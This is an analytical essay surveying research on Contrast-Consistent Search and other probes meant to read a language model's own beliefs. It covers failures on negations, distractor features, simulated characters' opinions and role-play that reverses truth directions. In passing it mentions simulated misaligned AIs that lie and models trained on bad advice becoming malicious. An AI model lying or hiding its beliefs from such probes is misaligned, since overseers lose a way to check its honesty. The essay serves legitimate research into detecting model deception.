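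### Low loss without truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found a failure on ordinary sentences, without an artificial distraction like random words at the end of a review. They tested probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using contrast pairs made of plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are closer to a statement and its negation than the question-and-answer texts Burns and colleagues mostly used. A shorter version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023), reports that CCS consistently reached a low loss, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The probes had found something that was consistent and confident, as the loss requires, but almost unrelated to truth.

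Probes trained with labels can also find something other than truth, so the lack of labels isn't the only cause. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on statements from several subjects. Depending on the layer, these probes were 81% to 83% accurate on a new set of scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing, as if the "not" had mostly had no effect on their output. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. Labels only rule out features that disagree with truth on the training set, so they can't rule out one such as "true and contains no negation" if that set contains hardly any negations.

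Some later evidence suggests that CCS probes can respond to the meaning of a negation. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) trained CCS probes on pairs of harmful and harmless statements in 16 models. In one dataset, the two statements differed by the word "not", and in a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A probe that detects only the extra word should do equally well on both. In the larger models, two measures of how coherently the probe treated opposite statements were clearly worse with "ttt". This support is modest because Sadiekh and colleagues kept only the layers where the probes already separated the statements fairly well, and because harmfulness is not the same as falsehood.

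### Normalizing within clusters

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) proposed a remedy for distractions like the banana. The method first averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. The texts differ in their answer word and in whether they are true, so these differences should largely cancel, leaving what the texts share, such as the added word. An algorithm then clusters the pairs by these averages, and the method normalizes the activations separately within each cluster.

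The banana example shows why this helps. Within the banana cluster, the troublesome combination is 1 for every "Positive" text and 0 for every "Negative" text, so it is identical to the answer word. Subtracting the averages removes both.

In Laurito and colleagues' version of the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B, ordinary CCS was 53% accurate on the sentiment of the reviews, and cluster normalization raised this to 77%. It also raised PCA's accuracy from 51% to 81%, while a supervised probe reached 94%. Laurito and colleagues confirmed the benefit on other models. They also found that distractions generally misled ordinary CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, particularly when the distraction was a character's opinion.

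Cluster normalization relies on the averaged activations containing no information about the right answer. It also seems likely to make the balance problem worse. Clusters could contain as few as five pairs, and if most questions in a cluster have the same correct answer, subtracting the cluster's averages also removes much of the truth feature. Someone without labels couldn't check whether this had happened.

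### Where the accuracy comes from

If the loss fits so many features, something else must explain why CCS often finds truth. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with observing that CCS's success comes mostly from the contrast pairs. The CCS paper already contained evidence for this. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations in each pair and ran PCA on the differences, which averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Once normalization has removed the difference caused by the answer word, truth is often the largest difference left between the two texts in a pair.

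PCA is less different from CCS than it looks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the normalized "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Both have an average of zero, so, as Laurito and colleagues set out, the variance that PCA maximizes is

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two halves of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. PCA thus selects for both properties without a specially designed loss, but it selects equally for any other feature that differs strongly between the halves.

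Schouten and Bloem found evidence for the same conclusion when they removed one loss term at a time. On Amazon reviews, the confidence term alone gave 94% accuracy and the consistency term alone gave 67%, although the method's name suggests that consistency matters more. This gap was even wider than the one on film reviews. They then compared the learned directions with the principal components of the activations of film reviews. Probes trained only for confidence pointed largely along the first component, and probes trained only for consistency pointed almost entirely away from the leading components. A direction along which the activations barely vary gives probabilities near 0.5 for everything, which makes it trivially consistent.

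Consistency still seems to matter when truth is not the most prominent difference. Schouten and Bloem also read the activations one token later, at the full stop after the answer. PCA on the differences then failed on three of their nine datasets, and CCS did not (accuracies in percent):

| Dataset | CCS (median) | First component | Component closest to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 92 (second) |
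| Cities and their countries | 98 | 51 | 97 (second) |
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 | 94 (fourth) |

Truth was still easy to read in all three cases, but some other feature varied more. CCS did not find that feature, probably because the feature's values for the two halves of a pair were not reliably opposite.

CCS has no such protection against a feature that is as consistent as truth. Schouten and Bloem found one in COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects that Burns and colleagues had also used. CCS typically scored about 55% on this dataset, though an occasional probe reached 68%. To find out why, they reformulated the method to return a ranked list of directions instead of just one. The top direction separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. For example, one question gives two possible effects of a host serving dinner to his guests: the guests went hungry, or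 they were gracious. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

Nobody had planted this distraction. Schouten and Bloem identified it by reading the examples with the most extreme values. This worked because anyone can see whether a sentence describes something pleasant.

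## Whose beliefs does the method find?

A feature that tracks what a particular person believes would be much harder to recognise than one that tracks pleasantness, because a person's beliefs are also about what is true and are usually correct. Robert_AIZI's third reservation is that a model may contain many such features. This would be a problem even if CCS made no mistakes on ordinary datasets.

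### Burns's case for a short list

Burns had raised this problem in a companion post to the CCS paper. He imagined a future language model that knows more than people do but is still trained to predict human text. Representing what a human would say would help such a model make its predictions, and CCS might find that representation instead of the model's own belief. Burns considered this one of the more serious worries about his method, and he acknowledged that the paper did not show how to tell the two apart. He also guessed that the models of the time represented only something like what a human would say.

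He still thought the problem was solvable, for four reasons:

1. A model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. It is often useful to track whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt asks.
2. A modified CCS could find all of these features by searching repeatedly for low-loss probes that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
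3. One of them will be what the model itself takes to be true, because the model needs this to predict text by a truthful and very knowledgeable author.
4. A few more bits of information will then pick out the right one, and one can obtain those bits without labels.

Each bit halves the list, so one bit is enough to choose between two candidates, and three bits are enough to choose among eight. Burns expected to need one to three bits. He thought that even ten, enough for 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different.

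Burns proposed two tests for the last step. The first uses questions that only a superhuman model could answer. A feature for human opinion should give these answers a probability near 0.5, while the feature for the model's own belief should give a probability near 0 or 1. The second test is for a model that also represents what a misaligned AI would say. That feature and the model's own belief disagree exactly when the simulated AI lies. Burns suggested that a model must keep track of the lies to simulate a liar, so the liar's representations should predict the disagreements better than the honest ones do.

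A commenter objected to the first test because people can be confident and wrong, especially when something has deceived them. In the example of the diamond in the vault, someone watching faked footage is sure the diamond is there, so a feature representing that person's opinion would look as confident as the model's own belief. The test would work better on questions that people know they can't answer.

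### Hundreds of viewpoints

Burns had suggested three truth-like features: a human's, an aligned AI's and a misaligned AI's. Robert_AIZI thought there could be hundreds, because language models are good at role-play and so must capture much of the diversity of human opinion. For example, there could be one feature for an anarcho-syndicalist with superhuman knowledge and another for a bland liberal. The features would overlap and disagree in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. He allowed that latent knowledge might give a stronger signal than the other features, but he wanted to see an experiment test this.

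Picking one feature out of several hundred takes eight or nine bits, which is within the range Burns was prepared to accept. The number of features therefore matters less than whether a search can separate them and whether anyone can then recognise the right one. A probe that is wrong on 29% of questions makes both harder, because its errors can hide the difference between two viewpoints that disagree on only a few questions.

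Another commenter under Burns's post argued that the number could be far larger. Suppose a model stores each of $d$ unrelated facts along its own direction, with the value +1 for a text that asserts the fact and −1 for a text that denies it. A probe that gives each direction a weight of either +1 or −1 assigns opposite values to every assertion and its denial, so it is truth-like. There are $2^d$ such probes. With three facts, one of the eight probes gets every fact right, one gets every fact wrong, and the other six get some right and some wrong.

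The commenter thought this exact arrangement was unlikely, but suggested that real models might store groups of related claims in a similar way, such as claims that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. Twenty groups would allow about a million truth-like probes. Someone could supply the missing bits by labelling one question from each group, but only if people knew the answer to at least one question in every group.

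The same commenter proposed avoiding the choice by treating a plan as dangerous if any prominent, consistent probe classifies it differently from plans that are obviously fine. This would raise false alarms whenever a simulated human is wrongly worried, but it should catch a bad plan as long as one of the probes captures the model's own belief.

### Twenty probes, perhaps one feature

Roger ran a version of the repeated search that Burns had in mind. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, he trained a CCS probe, then trained another whose direction had to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the first, and continued until he had 20. On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, accuracy went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second and declined only slightly over the rest. Roger noted that combinations of these probes often work too, so he estimated that identifying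 the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits rather than one to three.

Burns replied that the probes might all sort statements in the same way. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions, many different planes can pass between them. For example, suppose every true statement sits at $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ and every false one at $(-1, -1, \ldots, -1)$. Each coordinate is then a perfect classifier and the coordinates are all orthogonal, but they classify every statement the same way, so for Burns's purposes they are one feature.

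Burns found support in another of Roger's experiments. Roger removed a single direction from the data, the difference between the average true and average false activations. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%. Burns concluded that there was probably just one truth-like feature, functionally speaking.

A small example shows that this doesn't follow. Let $a$ and $b$ be the opinions of two simulated people, each +1 or −1, and let each person be right 90% of the time, independently of the other. They disagree on 18% of statements, so their viewpoints differ. The average $(a, b)$ is $(0.8, 0.8)$ for true statements and $(-0.8, -0.8)$ for false ones. Removing the direction between these averages leaves only the difference $a - b$, which has the same distribution for true and false statements. A probe trained on what remains can only guess, even though the data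 contained two viewpoints. Commenters under Roger's post similarly suggested that this result may have more to do with linear algebra than with language models.

To count distinct beliefs, one has to compare the probes' answers question by question, preferably on questions where people disagree. Accuracy alone is not enough, because two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 17% of the questions. Roger's datasets were also easy, with questions such as whether a film review is positive, on which an anarchist and a liberal would mostly agree.

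### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues cite Robert_AIZI's post for the hypothesis that role-play gives a model many truth-like features, and they agree with him rather than with Burns. They argue that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Two of their experiments tested whether unsupervised probes can detect the opinion of a character called Alice.

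In the first, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. A sentence after each review gave her opinion, positive or negative at random, and the two possible answers followed. On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The instruction-trained version of T5 gave a similarly clear result only when Alice repeated her view several times.

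Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation than the probe detecting a character's belief. Alice's opinion and the final answer each contain the word "positive" or "negative", and the probe may only detect whether the two words match. The prompt also makes Alice's answer the natural continuation of the text, since everyone copies her.

The second experiment avoided the matching words. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and each prompt began with examples of Alice's answers. Alice dislikes capitalism, so she answered wrongly when the topic was a company and correctly otherwise. Each prompt ended with a text without an answer from Alice, and half of these final texts were about companies.

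Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's wrong answers for companies but were accurate on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers, but plots of the activations showed four clusters, split both by the correct topic and by what Alice would say. The activations contained two truth-like features, and the random starting point determined which one CCS found.

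It is less clear that either feature is a belief. According to the prompt, Alice "always says the wrong answer" about companies, so she apparently knows the right one. A probe that matches her answers predicts what she says rather than what she thinks. The experiments also don't refute Burns's first claim, which was about features a model represents consistently and made an exception for viewpoints the prompt brings up. They show that a prompt can add a competing feature, but they don't count how many such features a model represents from one text to the next.

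Zhu and colleagues found better evidence that beliefs can coexist, in an experiment described in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used short stories in which the main character may be mistaken about something. Linear probes on the activations could detect both whether a statement was true in the story and whether the character believed it. Since both viewpoints are simple enough for a linear probe to find, simplicity can't be relied on to single out the truth. Another commenter under Burns's post had hoped that it could.

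### What a role does to the truth direction

Burns and Robert_AIZI both pictured a fixed set of features, one for each viewpoint. Later work suggests that a single direction can also track different viewpoints at different times.

Schouten and colleagues tested how much the text before a statement affects CCS and three other kinds of probe, on models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one of their examples, the text describes a picture of four children playing in water, and the statement is that the children are wet. The probes generally responded to such supporting evidence, as a measure of belief should, but they also responded to unrelated sentences.

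Role-play has a much stronger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used labelled questions to find a "factuality" direction in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They included examples in which the model had been told it was "opposite day" and should answer everything wrongly, so that the direction would not simply follow the model's answers. Then they replayed whole conversations to the model and checked how the direction classified answers to new questions.

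After a conversation in which the AI claimed to be conscious, or one in which it preached about chakras and called itself a god, the direction reversed on questions about that topic, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones. General science questions were largely unaffected. When the script had two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the direction reversed each time the speaker changed. A science-fiction story on a similar theme had much less effect, which suggests that playing a part matters more than reading about one. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

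Lampinen and colleagues also ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on general facts when no conversation came first. After the conversations, these probes were often at or below chance on the topic discussed. Many even fell below chance on general facts, although the model still answered 95% of those correctly. In that situation, asking the model would have worked better than using CCS.

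Sturgeon and colleagues found much more stability when they had models play historical characters. They collected false claims that the characters would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. They scored these claims with supervised probes, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised these claims' scores by only 0.05, and a more thorough kind of character training raised them by 0.12. The largest shift, 0.28, was in false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities. It came from training on bad medical advice, which makes a model malicious in general.

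They also looked for a direction that separates false claims the character would accept from false claims the character would reject. It was almost orthogonal to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (1 would mean the same direction). Most pairs of directions in such a large space are nearly orthogonal, so this mainly shows that the two are different features. The character's direction would also have to give a claim and its negation opposite values to be truth-like. Still, the result is encouraging for Burns because it suggests that a truth probe need not become a probe for the character's opinions.

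It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the "Yes" or "No" of the model's own answer, which is a natural place for the model to represent whether the answer suits its role. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used statements made by the user, but their results changed little when the model made the statements instead. The studies also differed in their topics and in the length of the role-play. For CCS, the less encouraging study, by Lampinen and colleagues, is probably the better guide, because it tested CCS itself and used the same question-and-answer format.

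### Searching for labels instead of directions

The label search in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, whose authors include both Burns and Roger, does not look for a direction at all. If $D$ is the set of labelled examples, with texts $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the search tries to maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other examples}) - I(D)$$

The sum is large when the model can confidently predict each label from the rest. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It usually keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

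One of the paper's examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Consistency requires exactly one claim in each opposing pair to be true, which leaves four possible labellings. CCS's loss can't distinguish between them, but the new method can, because the most natural labelling for a model that has learned what "harmless" means is the one that favours both honesty and correct code.

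Wen and colleagues present this as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features satisfy logical consistency, but it is only a partial answer. The labels a committed anarchist would give are also easy to predict from one another, and a model that is good at role-play should be able to infer the anarchist from a few examples. Mutual predictability favours whichever viewpoint is most natural to the model for the task, which may not be its own. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their method did no better than guessing when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun.

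Another of their experiments does bear on Burns's worry that such methods recover only what a human would say. The task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the unsupervised method reached 80%, matching a method trained on the correct labels. So it found something more accurate than the annotators' opinions. But a model may well learn to infer facts about an author by predicting text, so the result may not hold for questions that human writers systematically get wrong.

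### When truth is not the strongest signal

Canavan and colleagues gave the most direct answer to Robert_AIZI's request for an experiment on the strength of the signal. They used political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Every method they tested on Llama 3.1 8B followed the leaning label when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly all of them still did when it asked about accuracy. A model of this size may be unable to distinguish many of the true claims from the false ones, which would weaken the signal for truth, but anyone using these methods on hard questions would face the same difficulty.

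The exceptions were ensembles, which combine the first 128 or 256 principal components instead of using just one. This resembles Burns's plan to find many candidates first and choose among them later, so the result slightly supports that plan. But ensembles did not reliably help on the other tests.

Canavan and colleagues took mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a distraction to one of the two solutions at random. A character's approval lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two. The character's opinion lowered accuracy the most, as the role-play argument would predict.

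The tests with unbalanced data gave more mixed results. With 99% or 100% safe examples in training, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 AUROC at separating safe from malicious computer commands. A supervised probe trained only on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the smaller one. On the mathematics problems, CCS did worse after training only on correct solutions, as expected, but did as well as usual or better after training only on incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues found the second result surprising, because normalization should remove the truth in both cases.

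Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a method's scores on the mixture of mathematics and political value judgments came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean equal confidence on both, and a good method would have a much higher share. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a share of 60%.

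Burns's first test relies on human opinion being undecided on questions too hard for people. But the confidence loss in CCS penalises a probability of 0.5, so training on such questions pushes the probe away from the undecided answers that would show it had found human opinion. Training on easier questions and then applying the probe to the hard ones would avoid that pressure, but human opinion and the model's own belief mostly agree on the easier questions.
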